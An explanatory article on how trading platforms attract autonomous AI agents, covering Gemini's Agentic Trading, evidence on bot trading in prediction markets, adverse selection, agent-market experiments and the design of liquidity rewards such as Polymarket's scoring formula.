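# Platform incentives for autonomous AI agents, and the duties that come with them

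## What it means for a platform to attract AI agents

A platform incentive for AI agents is anything a market's operator offers to attract autonomous software. The *platform* is the organisation that runs the market and sets its rules; a financial trading platform is also called a venue. An *AI agent* is software, usually built on a language model or a learning algorithm, that chooses and carries out transactions without a person approving each one. Its *principal* is the person or firm that it acts for and whose account it uses. The incentive, or *inducement*, may be money, easier access or looser terms of use. Most examples so far come from finance, where the rules and evidence are most developed.

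### Gemini's Agentic Trading

Gemini, an American cryptocurrency exchange unrelated to Google's AI model of the same name, made such an offer in April 2026. Its product, Agentic Trading, lets a customer connect an AI model such as Claude or ChatGPT to a trading account. The connection uses the exchange's *API*, an interface through which software sends orders and reads data without a website or app. It also uses the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), an open standard that lets AI models call outside tools. According to Gemini's set-up page for developers (2026), the customer only needs to obtain an API key and a matching secret, install a small program called an MCP server, and enter the key and secret in the AI tool's settings.

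From then on the agent can do whatever the API allows. Gemini's launch post, *Introducing Agentic Trading on Gemini* (2026), listed placing trades, monitoring markets and managing risk. The company also supplied three ready-made functions, called Trading Skills, which fetch current market data, the gap between the best buying and selling prices, and past prices. These functions only read data, and the agent buys and sells through the API. Gemini's sample instructions are simple: sell bitcoin when the price reaches $100,000, or buy it when the gap narrows to 0.01%. Trading software could follow orders like these long before language models existed, but customers can now give them in plain English. They can also give much vaguer instructions and leave the model to work out what to trade and when.

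Gemini earns a fee on each trade, and trading was shrinking. In the first quarter, volume fell to $6.3 billion from $13.5 billion a year earlier, and exchange revenue fell 27% to $17.2 million (Gemini, 2026). In the second quarter, volume was $3.8 billion, down from $11.3 billion a year earlier, and exchange revenue was $12.5 million (Gemini, 2026). Gemini therefore earned roughly 27 cents on every $100 traded in the first quarter and 33 cents in the second. At those rates, an agent that trades day and night is valuable to Gemini whether or not its owner makes any money. How much volume Agentic Trading has brought in is unknown, because the second-quarter results include no figure for it and the whole crypto market was weak at the time.

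### One trade, step by step

Suppose a token sells for about $100 on an exchange like Gemini. The exchange keeps an *order book*, a list of offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet accepted. The highest offer to buy is $99.90 and the lowest offer to sell is $100.10. The 20-cent difference is the *spread*. Ana's agent placed the $99.90 offer, for ten tokens. Ana is the *maker* because her offer was already in the book when Ben's agent sent an order through the API to sell ten tokens immediately. The exchange matches Ben's order with Ana's offer, which makes Ben the *taker*, and ten tokens change hands for $999.

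Ana and Ben both pay for the service. Gemini's *ActiveTrader Fee Schedule* (2026), which covers API orders, sets the smallest accounts' rates at 0.6% for makers and 1.2% for takers. Ana, as the maker, would pay $5.99 and Ben, as the taker, would pay $11.99, so the exchange would collect about $18.

Makers get the lower rate because their waiting orders supply *liquidity*, which is how much can be bought or sold at once without moving the price far. If Ben had twenty tokens to sell and the next offer to buy in the book were $99.50, his second ten would sell for 40 cents less apiece. A participant who continuously offers both to buy and to sell is a *market maker*, and earns money from the spread. At the lowest tier, this loses money. If Ana buys ten tokens at $99.90 and later sells them at $100.10, as maker both times, she makes $2 on the trades but pays $12 in fees. An account that trades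 $50 million a month pays no maker fee on Gemini and would keep the $2.

### Tolerating, permitting and inducing

Agents can turn up at a platform that has done nothing to attract them, so their presence is weak evidence of what its operator wanted. *Who's trading your crypto?* (Ang, 2026) reports findings by the research lab Transluce that AI agents repeatedly tried and failed to submit trades on the crypto exchange Quidax on 19 and 20 September 2026.

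A platform *tolerates* agents when its staff leave them alone, even though its rules forbid them or don't mention them. It *permits* them when it openly allows software to trade on the same terms as everyone else. It goes further and *designs inducements* when it changes a price, an interface or a rule in order to bring agents in. Gemini changed an interface by building an MCP server, which is meant for AI models to use. It did not change a price, since its fee schedule is the same for API orders and for orders that people type into its ActiveTrader screen.

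The words "in order to" make the test hard to apply because they require a judgment about the platform's purpose. In the second quarter of 2026, Gemini also introduced new maker and taker incentives on its prediction market, where people trade contracts on the outcome of real events, and improved the API that market makers use there. Gemini did not connect any of this with AI agents in its results. On the available evidence, it made these changes to encourage traders to supply liquidity, though agents might also benefit. But a platform could avoid the test by never using the word "agent" in a programme that mostly agents will join, so judging purpose fairly requires considering who can use the change in practice as well as what the platform announced.

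A platform can also both attract and deter agents. Polymarket, a large prediction market that runs on cryptocurrency, has published an open-source toolkit for building agents. In January 2026 it also began charging takers a fee on its 15-minute crypto contracts. Jeff (2026), in *70% of the profits from the head wallet come from bots*, an analysis for the investment firm IOSG Ventures, describes that fee as a measure against an automated strategy of watching prices on bigger exchanges and buying on Polymarket before its own prices caught up. One account using the strategy had been winning 98% of its trades, and its cumulative win rate later dropped to 54.7%. Since the toolkit encourages agents and the fee discourages them, it makes more sense to apply the test to each change than to the company.

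### Who is involved

Gemini's customers deal with the exchange directly, but in other arrangements they go through more companies. Public, a New York investing app, announced in September 2026 that its users could have AI agents trade on Kalshi, one of the largest prediction markets. *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes the process. A user tells Public's chatbot what to do, such as buy an investment when the odds of an event change. The chatbot turns the request into a visual plan of fixed rules. Once the user approves the plan, it runs as fixed code, and the agent cannot trade outside the plan's conditions. Kalshi provides the contracts and handles the trades.

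| Party | What it does | Agentic Trading on Gemini | Public's agents on Kalshi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Runs the market and sets its rules | Gemini | Kalshi |
| Principal | Owns the account and gives the instructions | The customer | Public's user |
| Agent developer | Builds the software around the model | The customer or another firm, with Gemini's tools | Public |
| Model provider | Supplies the AI model | Anthropic, OpenAI or another company | Whoever supplies the model behind Public's chatbot |
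| Broker | Passes the customer's orders to the platform | None | Public |
| Other side of the trade | Buys what the agent sells, or sells what it buys | Other Gemini customers | Other Kalshi traders |

The number of parties matters when something goes wrong. Suppose an agent on Gemini sells 1,000 tokens when its owner meant ten. The owner may have worded the instruction badly, the model may have misread it, the MCP server may have garbled the number, or the exchange may have set no limit on what the agent could sell. The buyer did nothing wrong and will want to keep the tokens. On Public, the user should be able to see the same mistake in the plan before approving it, which shifts much of the blame to the user.

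Trading software is old. Liz Martin, head of Coinbase's institutional business, told Ang that algorithmic traders "have been using machine learning forever". Traditionally, though, a regulated firm writes and tests a strategy, then runs it under staff who know what it is supposed to do. A general-purpose agent typically belongs to a private individual with no compliance department. Its behavior depends on a short written instruction and on a model that another company built and may update, so even its owner may be unable to predict how it will trade.

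Many cases fall between those two. Public's product uses a language model to write the rules, then runs them much as an old-fashioned algorithm would. Jeff points out that AI coding assistants have turned automated strategies from "serious projects" into "weekend prototypes", so private individuals can now run fixed-strategy bots too. A platform's rules may need to treat who runs the software separately from how predictable it is.

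### Rules that people and agents want to follow

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies which rules lead self-interested participants to an outcome the designer wants. A *mechanism* is a set of rules that determines what happens and who pays whom for every combination of participants' actions. One example is an order book together with its fee schedule. The designer has to write these rules without full information. An exchange does not know what a token is worth to each trader, and often cannot tell whether two accounts have the same owner, so its rules must still work when participants use what they know for their own benefit.

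Two conditions matter most. Let u(a) be what a participant expects to gain from an action a, and let a* be the action the designer hopes for. The rule is *incentive compatible* if u(a*) ≥ u(a) for every other action the participant could take, which means that no alternative is better for the participant than behaving as intended. The *participation constraint* is u(a*) ≥ r, where r is what the participant would get by staying away. Each party the market needs must expect to gain by joining, or at least not to lose.

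Ana loses $10 each time she buys and resells ten tokens, so an exchange that wants her as a market maker must give her at least $10 per round trip, through a payment or a lower fee. In practice it must give more, because the price can move against her between the purchase and the sale. This participation constraint sets the minimum reward, and incentive compatibility sets the maximum. Ana could fake a round trip by trading with herself through a second account, which is called a *wash trade*. This would cost her $12 in maker fees and $24 in taker fees, so it becomes profitable once the reward exceeds $36. A reward between the minimum and maximum gives her no reason to wash trade, but other tricks might still be profitable.

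The people on the other side of the trade also have a participation constraint: trading has to be worthwhile for them, and it may not be. *How much of Polymarket is bots?* (2026), by the blockchain data company Bitquery, adds up the results of everyone who traded Polymarket contracts that opened and settled between 11 and 19 August 2026. It reports that 3,362 automated accounts lost $2.8 million after fees and 84,417 other accounts lost $3.9 million, or about $840 per automated account and $46 for each of the rest. These losses don't prove that trading wasn't worthwhile, because nine days is a short period and people may trade for amusement or use a contract as insurance. But fewer than 4 in 100 of the accounts that arrived in February were trading six months later.

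### How many agents are trading

By late September 2026 more than 150,000 customers of the American broker Robinhood had opened accounts for AI agents, according to company figures that Ang reported. Robinhood has roughly 29 million users, so about one in 200 had done so. Some of these accounts may not be trading. The large crypto exchanges OKX, Binance and Bybit have also introduced agent features.

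The best evidence on trading itself comes from Polymarket, which settles on a public blockchain. Bitquery examined every trade there from September 2025 to mid-August 2026, made by 2.35 million wallets (accounts). It classed a wallet as machine-run if, in any month, the wallet placed orders in all 24 hours of at least one day and typically waited less than a minute between orders. The 12,685 wallets that met that test, 0.5% of the total, made 63% of the trades and 28% of the trading by value. Their share of trading by value was highest when speed matters most, at 55% in the last 15 minutes before a market settled, compared with 16% when more than a week remained.

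These figures depend on the method. The share of money falls to 24% if a wallet counts as a machine only in the months when it passed the test. It rises to 44% if the test uses the times when orders were filled instead of when the wallet placed them, but this can make a person look like a machine, because a large order can keep filling while its owner sleeps. Bitquery treats its main figure as a minimum, because a program that rests at night or trades slowly looks like a person. Counting wallets is also not the same as counting people, because, as *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) points out, one person may use several wallets and several people may share one.

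A looser definition gives a very different result. Joshua Della Vedova of the University of San Diego labelled a wallet a bot if it averaged at least 50 trades per active day or made at least 1,000 in total, according to The Edge Singapore's coverage of Polymarket's trading records. Pew Research Center's *What we know about the typical Polymarket user* (2026) found that 11% of 11,989 sampled accounts made 1,000 or more trades in six weeks. Pew did not call these accounts bots, but all of them would count as bots under the 1,000-trade rule. However, 1,000 trades in six weeks is only about 24 a day, which a keen person could manage by hand. Pew drew its sample from recent trades on ten busy events, which favours active accounts, so 11% is probably too high for Polymarket as a whole.

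Several widely repeated figures cannot be traced to any method. In March 2026 the news site CoinDesk published *AI agents are quietly rewriting prediction market trading*, which put the share of Polymarket wallets using AI agents at more than 30%. It credited the analytics platform LayerHub but did not explain how LayerHub identified agents. The article was largely an interview with the head of Valory, a company that builds trading agents. Two months earlier, *The Great Prediction War* (Noda, 2026) had given "over 30%" as the share of *trades* made by AI agents. The shares of wallets and trades can differ widely, as Bitquery's results show. By Valory's own figures, its Polymarket agent, Polystrat, made about 4,200 trades in roughly its first month, on a market where Bitquery counted 1.65 billion trades in under a year.

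PYMNTS's *Most Polymarket Users Lose Money as Top Accounts Win Big* reports a Bloomberg analysis that found 5% of wallets accounted for 75% of Polymarket's volume. A popular version of this claim, which Jeff repeats, adds that these wallets are all apparently bots, but the reported finding is about concentration and would hold even if every wallet belonged to a person. The claim that 14 of the 20 most profitable wallets are bots rests on one commentator's inspection of a leaderboard.

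None of the Polymarket counts distinguishes agents built on language models from simple scripts. Robinhood can give a number because its customers open a separate account for an agent, but on Polymarket an agent trades from the same kind of wallet as anyone else. Pew Research Center notes that Kalshi does not make this kind of user data available.

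## Deciding whether to bring agents in

A platform's operator has to decide whether to pay to attract more agents than would come anyway. The decision depends largely on how the new agents would trade. Most incentives attract some agents that leave orders in the book for others to trade against, and some that hunt for out-of-date orders and take money from whoever placed them.

### What agents can add

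New markets usually have few open orders. *The Market Is the Reward* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) argues that people supply liquidity where they are already looking, so prediction markets stay thin on all but prominent questions. The liquidity that exists may also be scattered across many related questions, according to *PredictionMarketBench* (2026), a framework for testing trading agents on past data. An agent can quote prices on hundreds of obscure contracts that no person would bother to watch.

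Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens, and the highest offer to buy is 40 cents while the lowest offer to sell is 50 cents. Someone who buys 100 contracts pays $50, although they are worth $45 at the midpoint of the two prices. If agents narrow the gap to 44 and 46 cents, the buyer pays $46, saving $4. The gain is smaller in a busier market. Ben, who sold ten tokens into a 20-cent spread in the earlier example, would receive 50 cents more if agents halved the spread. The exchange could give him the same 50 cents by cutting his fee from 1.2% to 1.15%.

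A platform can also buy liquidity without agents. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the economist Robin Hanson's solution for thin prediction markets, in which a formula sets the price and the platform covers the formula's losses. A parameter, b, sets the market's depth. With b at $1,000, a trader must spend about $223 to push a yes-or-no contract from 50 to 60 cents, and the platform can lose at most b × ln 2, or $693. With b at $100, the same push costs $22 and the maximum loss is $69. This is a useful benchmark for an agent programme because the platform knows the maximum cost in advance and traders can always get a price.

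Agents can also make prices reflect news sooner, though how useful that is depends on the news. Chen and colleagues point out that trading early on information everyone will soon have earns a private profit and does little for anyone else. Uncovering information that would otherwise have stayed hidden is more useful, but agents do not always combine their information well. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents traded in a prediction market, and prices became less efficient as the problem grew more complex. The agents failed the hardest version, even though it was a form of a well-known logic puzzle whose solution is almost certainly in their training data.

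Sometimes the news behind a trade is secret. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* examined Polymarket's contracts on major military events. It found that certain wallets, which it calls Orcas, consistently bet first, and that bots and very large accounts followed. This pattern fits traders watching the public blockchain for bets that look like an insider's and copying them. The Orcas earned the highest returns, but the followers took most of the profit. Such copying makes prices more accurate, but it also rewards people for trading against anyone who didn't have the secret.

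### How a fast agent profits from a slow order

Carla trades by hand. She leaves an order to buy ten tokens at $99.90 each and goes to lunch. While she is away, news breaks that thieves have emptied the project's reserves, and the token is now worth about $95. An agent reads the news within a second and sells Carla ten tokens at $99.90. She has paid $999 for tokens worth about $950, so before fees she loses about $49 and the agent gains the same amount.

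Economists call this *adverse selection*. The traders who accept a standing offer are disproportionately those who know that it has become a bad one for the person who made it. Makers protect themselves by asking for a wider spread, and simple arithmetic gives the width. Let π be the share of Carla's trades that are with someone who has already read the news, and suppose that the news always moves the token by $5 against her. If she sets her price a distance s from the token's current value, she earns s from each uninformed trader and loses 5 − s to each informed one. She breaks even when

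(1 − π)s = π(5 − s), which simplifies to s = 5π.

If two traders in 100 are informed, s is 10 cents and the spread is 20 cents, as in the earlier example. She makes $9.80 from the other 98 and loses the same amount to the informed two. If ten in 100 are informed, s rises to 50 cents and the spread to $1. A programme that mainly attracts fast takers can therefore widen the spread it was supposed to narrow.

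Fast makers have the opposite effect. An agent that reads the news can cancel its orders in time, so it trades with fewer informed traders than Carla does and can profitably offer a narrower spread. This helps Ben, who only takes other traders' orders, but hurts Carla, who must match the narrower spread to trade at all. When news arrives, the agents cancel their orders, and hers is among the few that informed traders can still take.

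### Who gains and loses in live markets

In *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, Akey, Grégoire and colleagues studied 588 million Polymarket trades worth $67 billion and found that the top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of the profits. About 69% of traders have lost money since 2022, according to The Edge Singapore's account of the research. Successful traders tended to leave orders in the book for others to fill, while unsuccessful traders tended to fill existing orders.

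That looks like the reverse of Carla's experience. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett, 2026) offers an explanation based on 41.6 million trades on Kalshi. In markets about a single named subject, better-informed traders move prices more than they do in broader markets, yet makers earn twice as much per contract. The money comes from traders who keep overpaying for YES contracts in markets that mostly settle NO. A professional maker with thousands of trades can cover a few bad ones from these earnings, but Carla, with one order, may not be able to.

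Experience and volume are associated with better results in Kalshi's election markets too. The figures below come from *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026). The return is profit after fees per $100 traded.

| Trades made by the user | Share of users | Share of money traded | Return per $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | −$55.90 |
| 2–10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | −$9.60 |
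| 11–100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | −$9.50 |
| 101–5,000 | 5.1% | 14.6% | −$1.60 |
| More than 5,000 | 0.2% | 78.7% | +$1.50 |

Users in the last row either watch the market constantly or trade by algorithm, and the table doesn't show which. People who lose their first bet often stop, which makes the one-trade group look worse.

Traders can pick the right outcome most of the time and still lose money. BeInCrypto's *100,000 Polymarket Accounts Booked Four-Figure Losses Since 2025, Bloomberg Finds* reports Joshua Della Vedova's finding that ordinary traders on Polymarket picked the winning outcome more often than bots did, but lost money because they bought later, at worse prices. Someone who pays 90 cents for contracts that pay $1 and win 88% of the time loses an average of two cents on each. In Bloomberg's analysis, high-volume accounts made a total of $131 million, most of it in 823 accounts that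 each made more than $100,000. Less active traders lost the same amount.

Bots make some of their profit without predicting the outcome. If YES costs 48 cents and NO costs 49 cents, a bot can buy one of each for 97 cents and collect $1 whatever happens. *Prediction Markets Are Turning Into a Bot Playground* (Chepkova, 2026) cites an estimate that such arbitrage extracted about $40 million from Polymarket between April 2024 and April 2025. The trades correct the prices, and the three-cent profit comes from people whose orders were mispriced.

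This doesn't prove that bots caused the losses, since inexperienced traders also lose money in markets without bots. A comparison of the same market before and after professionals arrived would be better evidence. The closest available is a study of Kalshi that The American Prospect describes. Takers lost an average of 1.12% on every trade and makers gained 1.12%, whereas in the early days takers gained and makers lost. But Kalshi's contracts and customers changed over the same years, so the arrival of professional makers is only one possible reason for the reversal.

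The people who own agents often do badly too. In Bitquery's nine-day sample, automated accounts lost more per account than other accounts. In a live currency-trading test, HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* recorded results from a 9.9% gain for Alibaba's Qwen to a 15.1% loss for DeepSeek, and the models that traded most were not necessarily the most profitable. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026) examined 11 crypto funds with AI agents attached, whose tokens had 925,323 holders. Between October 2024 and November 2025, the funds built up more than $30 million in paper gains while the token holders lost $191.7 million. The study covers one boom and bust, and public records did not always show whether an agent or a person made the trades.

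### DX Terminal Pro

In February 2026, the company DXRG (2026) opened a market where only agents could trade, using real money. The agents' owners held ether, a cryptocurrency, in accounts called vaults. The agents traded 12 newly created joke tokens for 21 days, and the market periodically eliminated the weakest one. DXRG warned users that they could lose everything they deposited.

*Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which people funded 3,505 vaults, set five sliders for things like risk and trade size, and could add written instructions. They could pause an agent or withdraw idle money, but not choose a trade. Every agent ran on the same model, Qwen3-235B, and had to buy, sell or do nothing each time the system polled it. Software outside the model limited trade size and rejected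 invalid orders. Each trade cost 2.3% in fees, so buying a token and selling it again cost about 4.6%.

In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026), the same team reported that the median vault returned 0.492 times its stake, so a typical owner lost about half, and only 16.2% of vaults made a profit. Yet together, owners withdrew 4,589 of the 4,984 ether they had put in, or 92%. Both can be true if small vaults lost heavily while larger ones kept their money or gained, or if much of the ether was never traded. Trading came to about $20 million, which implies roughly $460,000 in fees, whether or not owners profited.

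The agents also tended to trade at the same time. On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active vaults bought the same token within an hour. On 3,878 occasions over the three weeks, at least ten vaults sold within ten minutes, and the vaults' holdings became steadily more alike. Agents that share a model and a prompt are likely to behave this way. In tests before launch, the developers moved one sentence about fees from the eighth paragraph of the prompt to the first, and the share of agents' reasoning that mentioned fees rose from 3% to 74%. A small edit could therefore have pushed thousands of accounts in the same direction at once.

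DXRG wrote all the published accounts of the outcome. Outsiders could check the results, because the trades are on a public blockchain and the company keeps a public dashboard of them, but no independent analysis appears to exist. The event was also an unusual market, with a deliberately punishing fee, tokens that had no price anywhere else, and only agents on the other side of each trade. Its results are weak evidence of how people fare against agents, but they do give a platform good reason to worry about the agents' owners.

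Barton and colleagues also found losses in a more ordinary setting. From June to August 2026, their second system ran hundreds of agents on the exchange Hyperliquid, mostly with pretend money at live prices. In the four days to 15 August, 41% of the agents' completed trades made money, compared with 50% for a sample of ordinary Hyperliquid traders. Over a week, 15% of the agents were in profit, compared with 53% of the ordinary traders. The researchers took that sample from a leaderboard, which may have favoured successful traders. Three leading models replayed 416 past decisions and showed no measurable difference in quality, so a better model would not obviously have helped.

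### Trials of markets run by agents

Researchers have also built markets to study agents under controlled conditions. Two live trials at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tested how well agents serve their owners. In Project Swap, which Chen and colleagues summarise from a 2026 report by Hitzig and colleagues, agents traded books for 201 people under fixed rules. Measured by their own rankings of the books, participants ended at 0.55 when 0.89 was attainable. About 85% of the shortfall arose because the agents did not know precisely what their owners wanted, so faster trading or a more liquid market would have helped these people little.

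Anthropic's *Project Deal* let agents haggle over people's belongings in four parallel markets. Two used only Claude Opus, and two mixed Opus with Haiku, a weaker model. According to NDTV, the agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in a week, though deals counted in only one of the four markets. Opus sold the same items for an average of $3.64 more than Haiku did, about a sixth of the average price, and in one case got $65 for a bike that Haiku sold for $38. Participants rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost the same, at 4.06 and 4.05 out of 7. People with a weaker agent didn't notice they were getting worse deals, so a platform can't rely on complaints or satisfaction surveys to find them.

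Outside finance, agents may buy and sell work or shop for their owners. *The Coasean Singularity?* sets out the case for welcoming them, which is that they could sharply reduce the cost of searching, negotiating and transacting. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* is an open-source simulation for testing such markets. Its agents can represent customers, businesses or both. Two other simulations show how much the rules matter.

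Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, had eight language models bid against each other and two simple programs over 100 rounds, with 16 jobs on offer in each. GPT-OSS-120B won the largest market share, 15.0%, by bidding low, and Llama 4 Maverick won only 3.7%. When the platform revealed winning prices, agents undercut each other and spent less time training. Paying for quality instead of a flat fee increased training. In a separate run with 100 randomly acting agents, concentration fell as the number of job types rose, because agents could specialise. The Gini coefficient, where 0 means that everyone gets an equal share, was 0.70 with one type of job and 0.24 with 64. The main experiments generated job performance from a skill score and used a formula in place of clients, so these effects may differ in size in a real market.

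In *Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026), 25 agents running on five models traded tasks and did the work themselves. The tasks were of 234 kinds, such as data analysis and editing, and the experiment had ten runs of 24 rounds. The value of each completed task, after computing costs, was 1.58 times as high as when agents had to do their own tasks. But the buyers, also agents, underpaid for 14% of the work that met an objective standard. Two changes that a platform might well have expected to help did not improve quality or wealth. Telling agents which model they were dealing with made them trade much more within their own model family but improved neither, and replacing unsuccessful agents six times as fast reduced both.

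Chen and colleagues tested how slow traders fare in a simulated prediction market with up to 60 contracts. Ten principals had strong agents, ten had weak ones, and ten slow traders acted in only 30% of the time steps. The platform could execute orders continuously or in *batches*, collecting orders for a while and then executing them all at one price, so that arriving first gave no advantage. Across 40 simulated worlds, batching changed the slow traders' average result from a loss of 3.4 to a gain of 9.2, in the simulation's units. It also raised the overall score, which rewards accurate prices and penalises wrongly settled contracts, from 2.53 to 4.69.

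Batches did not protect the slow traders in a more realistic test. When Claude Sonnet and Haiku 4.5 read invented news and supplied the agents' beliefs in six worlds, batches still improved the overall score but reduced the slow traders' result by about 0.8. The simple agents had reacted strongly to each news item and got ahead of the slow traders. Claude's beliefs were more moderate, so there was less of a head start for batches to remove. Six worlds make a small pilot, but the different results suggest that a platform should repeat its tests with the kind of agents it expects to attract.

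It is harder to test whether agents make a crisis worse. Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, trained three types of trading agent on hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies. The herd-follower earned a bonus for following recent price movements, the manipulator earned one for trading often, and the arbitrageur lost points for volatility and frequent trading. Herd-followers most often lost more than 2% in an hour, while the manipulators' bad spells were the rarest and longest. But each agent trained alone and could not move the price, so the experiment shows which strategies suffer in a crash, not which ones cause it. The results also come from a single training run per set-up, and on two of the coins one version of the arbitrageur stopped trading.

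A theoretical follow-up, *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026), does let trades move prices. In its model, a fixed herd of traders buys after the price rises and sells after it falls. Profit-seeking agents can trade with the herd, trade against it or stay out, and they close each position one period later. An agent that buys just before the herd can sell to it at a higher price, while one that bets against the herd has to buy back at that higher price and loses money. Without an outside price to pull the market back, betting against the herd is never rational, and agents that learn from their profits end up joining it. This herding is therefore most dangerous for a new token that trades in only one place, like those on DX Terminal Pro, and such markets have the strongest reason to pay for liquidity.

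### What to measure before launch

A platform should measure results separately for each group of users, since a gain for one can hide a loss for another. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) gives an example from Polymarket. When manipulators moved the price around the time of settlement, ordinary traders lost an average of $4,715 per round of a contract, compared with $221 in a normal round. Their share of all losses rose from 46.0% to 70.5%, while market makers' share hardly changed. A platform that listened mainly to its market makers would have missed the problem.

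| Group | What to measure |
|---|---|
| People who leave orders | How far the price has moved against them a minute and an hour after each trade |
| People who take | The whole cost of a trade: half the spread, the fee and any price movement that their own order causes |
| Agents' principals | The median result after fees, the share in profit, and what the same people would have made without an agent |
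| Everyone, in the worst hours | How much they could buy or sell within 1% of the usual price |

Carla's result on the first measure would be a loss of $4.90 a token. The platform should group accounts by how they traded before the trial, because the programme may change their behaviour. Medians matter as much as totals. In DX Terminal Pro, 92% of the ether came back out, but the median vault lost half its stake.

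Simulation is a cheap way to find bad rules, and the platform can then test the rest in a small live trial with capped stakes. It could choose at random which new contracts carry the agent reward and compare them with the others. It should also split some unrewarded contracts into two identical groups to see how far results differ by chance alone. Barton and colleagues found that agents with exactly the same instructions could end up about $3,500 apart. They also warn against treating each trade as separate evidence, because all trades on one day share the same market. Treating trades this way made their margins of error about 2.5 times too narrow. A few quiet weeks will not test liquidity under stress, but a platform can replay a day like 10 October 2025, when the three cryptocurrencies in Aldridge and colleagues' data fell by between 15% and 32% in an hour, and see which agents keep quoting.

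The platform should not launch if people who trade by hand do worse, after fees, in the rewarded contracts than in the unrewarded ones, even if spreads narrow and prices become more accurate. Chen and colleagues include the same condition in their definition of a well-designed market, which lets the designer pursue any overall goal as long as no person falls below a reference level, such as what they would have had in the existing market. A live trial can only check this for groups, so the platform has to measure results separately for people who leave orders and people who take them. The rule also makes commercial sense, because makers earn much of their money from people who trade by hand, and if those people leave, the platform will have to pay its agents more to stay. If the trial is too small to tell, the platform can extend it under the same caps, but it shouldn't treat the lack of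 a clear loss as permission to launch.

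## Writing the rule that pays for liquidity

A platform that pays for liquidity has to say exactly what earns the money. The wording matters more when agents earn it, because an owner can have software test thousands of quoting strategies against a published formula and keep whichever pays best.

### Four ways to pay

| Reward | When the platform pays | What it gives a maker reason to do |
|---|---|---|
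| Fee rebate | Someone trades against the maker's order | Quote where trading is already busy |
| Payment for standing quotes | An order waits in the book near the current price | Keep orders in the book, even in quiet markets |
| Payment for volume | A trader's total reaches a target | Trade more, especially just below the target |
| Retainer with duties | The maker meets minimum hours, size and spread | Stay in the market, but only at the minimum standard |

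Suppose Ana offers to buy 1,000 contracts at 49 cents and sell 1,000 at 51 cents, all day, on an obscure question, and only 100 contracts trade. A rebate of 0.2 cents a contract would pay her 20 cents, hardly worth the trouble. On a popular question where she trades 50,000 contracts, the same rebate would pay $100. Rebates therefore add most to markets that people already use. *Polymarket offers ‘maker rebate’ to increase liquidity in prediction markets* (Bulusu, 2026) describes a rebate that Polymarket introduced in January for its 15-minute crypto markets, where it had begun to charge takers.

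If the platform paid $10 a day for standing quotes, Ana would earn it on the obscure question even if nobody traded. The platform would be buying the chance to trade, which has some value to anyone who might want to trade later. But Ana would also have a reason to look for quotes that earn the payment and rarely fill.

Volume payments can encourage people to trade at a loss when they are close to a target. If Ana gets $500 for trading 100,000 contracts in a month and has reached 95,000 on the last day, the remaining 5,000 are worth an extra 10 cents each to her. She could lose nine cents on each and still profit. In August, staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which licenses American derivatives exchanges, warned about steep volume tiers for this reason, according to Chmiel (2026) in *CFTC Puts Prediction-Market Rewards Under the Microscope*.

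With a retainer, the platform might pay Ana $300 a day to keep a bid and an offer for at least 1,000 contracts each, no more than 4 cents apart, for 90% of the day. The platform knows what it will pay and what it will get. But Ana earns nothing extra for quoting 2 cents apart, so she will probably quote 4. The platform also has to check her performance and decide what happens when she falls short.

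Polymarket combines several of these in its market for perpetual futures, which are contracts that track an asset's price and never expire. Polymarket's *Liquidity Rewards* page for that market sets a budget of $75,000 a day, split equally between contracts. Each maker's score is

maker score^0.35 × liquidity score^0.65 × uptime.

The maker score depends on the account's share of all maker volume over the past seven days. The liquidity score depends on how much the account quotes, how close its quotes are to the midpoint, and how evenly they are split between the two sides. Uptime is the share of checks that find the account quoting on both sides, so an account that does so half as often scores half as much. With equal quotes and uptime, an account with 1% of maker volume still scores 58% as much as one with 25%, and anything above 25% adds nothing. But an account below 1% gets no reward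 however good its quotes are, so a newcomer must first trade for a while without rewards. Polymarket ignores trades between accounts that it knows belong together, which removes the simplest way to fake volume.

### Polymarket's formula, step by step

Polymarket's main programme pays only for standing quotes. An earlier version of Polymarket's *Liquidity Rewards* page says the company essentially copied the method from dYdX, a crypto derivatives exchange, and adapted it to yes-or-no contracts. The programme at first paid weekly, in a token called UMA, according to *An In-Depth Overview of Polymarket's Market Making Rewards Program*. It now pays daily, according to the current version of *Liquidity Rewards*. Makers do not have to apply.

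Each market has a minimum order size and a maximum distance from the midpoint. An order that is too small or too far from the midpoint earns nothing. In one of the documentation's sample markets, the minimum is 100 contracts, the maximum distance is 3 cents and the pool is $100 a day. Polymarket measures the distance from a "size-cutoff-adjusted midpoint", which presumably leaves out orders below the minimum size. Otherwise, someone could move the midpoint with a one-contract order and make other people's quotes ineligible.

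An eligible order scores its size multiplied by

S = ((v − s)/v)² × b,

where v is the maximum distance, s is the order's own distance and b is a multiplier for games in progress. With v at 3 cents and b at 1, an order for 1,000 contracts scores 1,000 at the midpoint, 444 at one cent away, 111 at two cents and zero at three. Because of the square, moving from two cents to one quadruples the score.

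Polymarket then adds up each maker's scores on the two sides of the market. One side is made up of orders to buy YES or sell NO. These belong together because a YES and a NO always pay $1 between them, so selling NO at 51 cents amounts to buying YES at 49. The other side is made up of orders to sell YES or buy NO.

The documentation's worked example does not follow this rule. It counts an order to buy YES at 48.5 cents and an order to sell NO at 50.5 cents on the second side, although the formula counts both on the first. The example's arithmetic gives side totals of 111 and 175 and a final score of 111. Under the formula, the same orders give totals of 275 and 11 and a final score of 92. A developer who copied the example into an agent would have it quote on the wrong side of the market. A platform could prevent such mistakes by publishing a small program that scores any set of orders.

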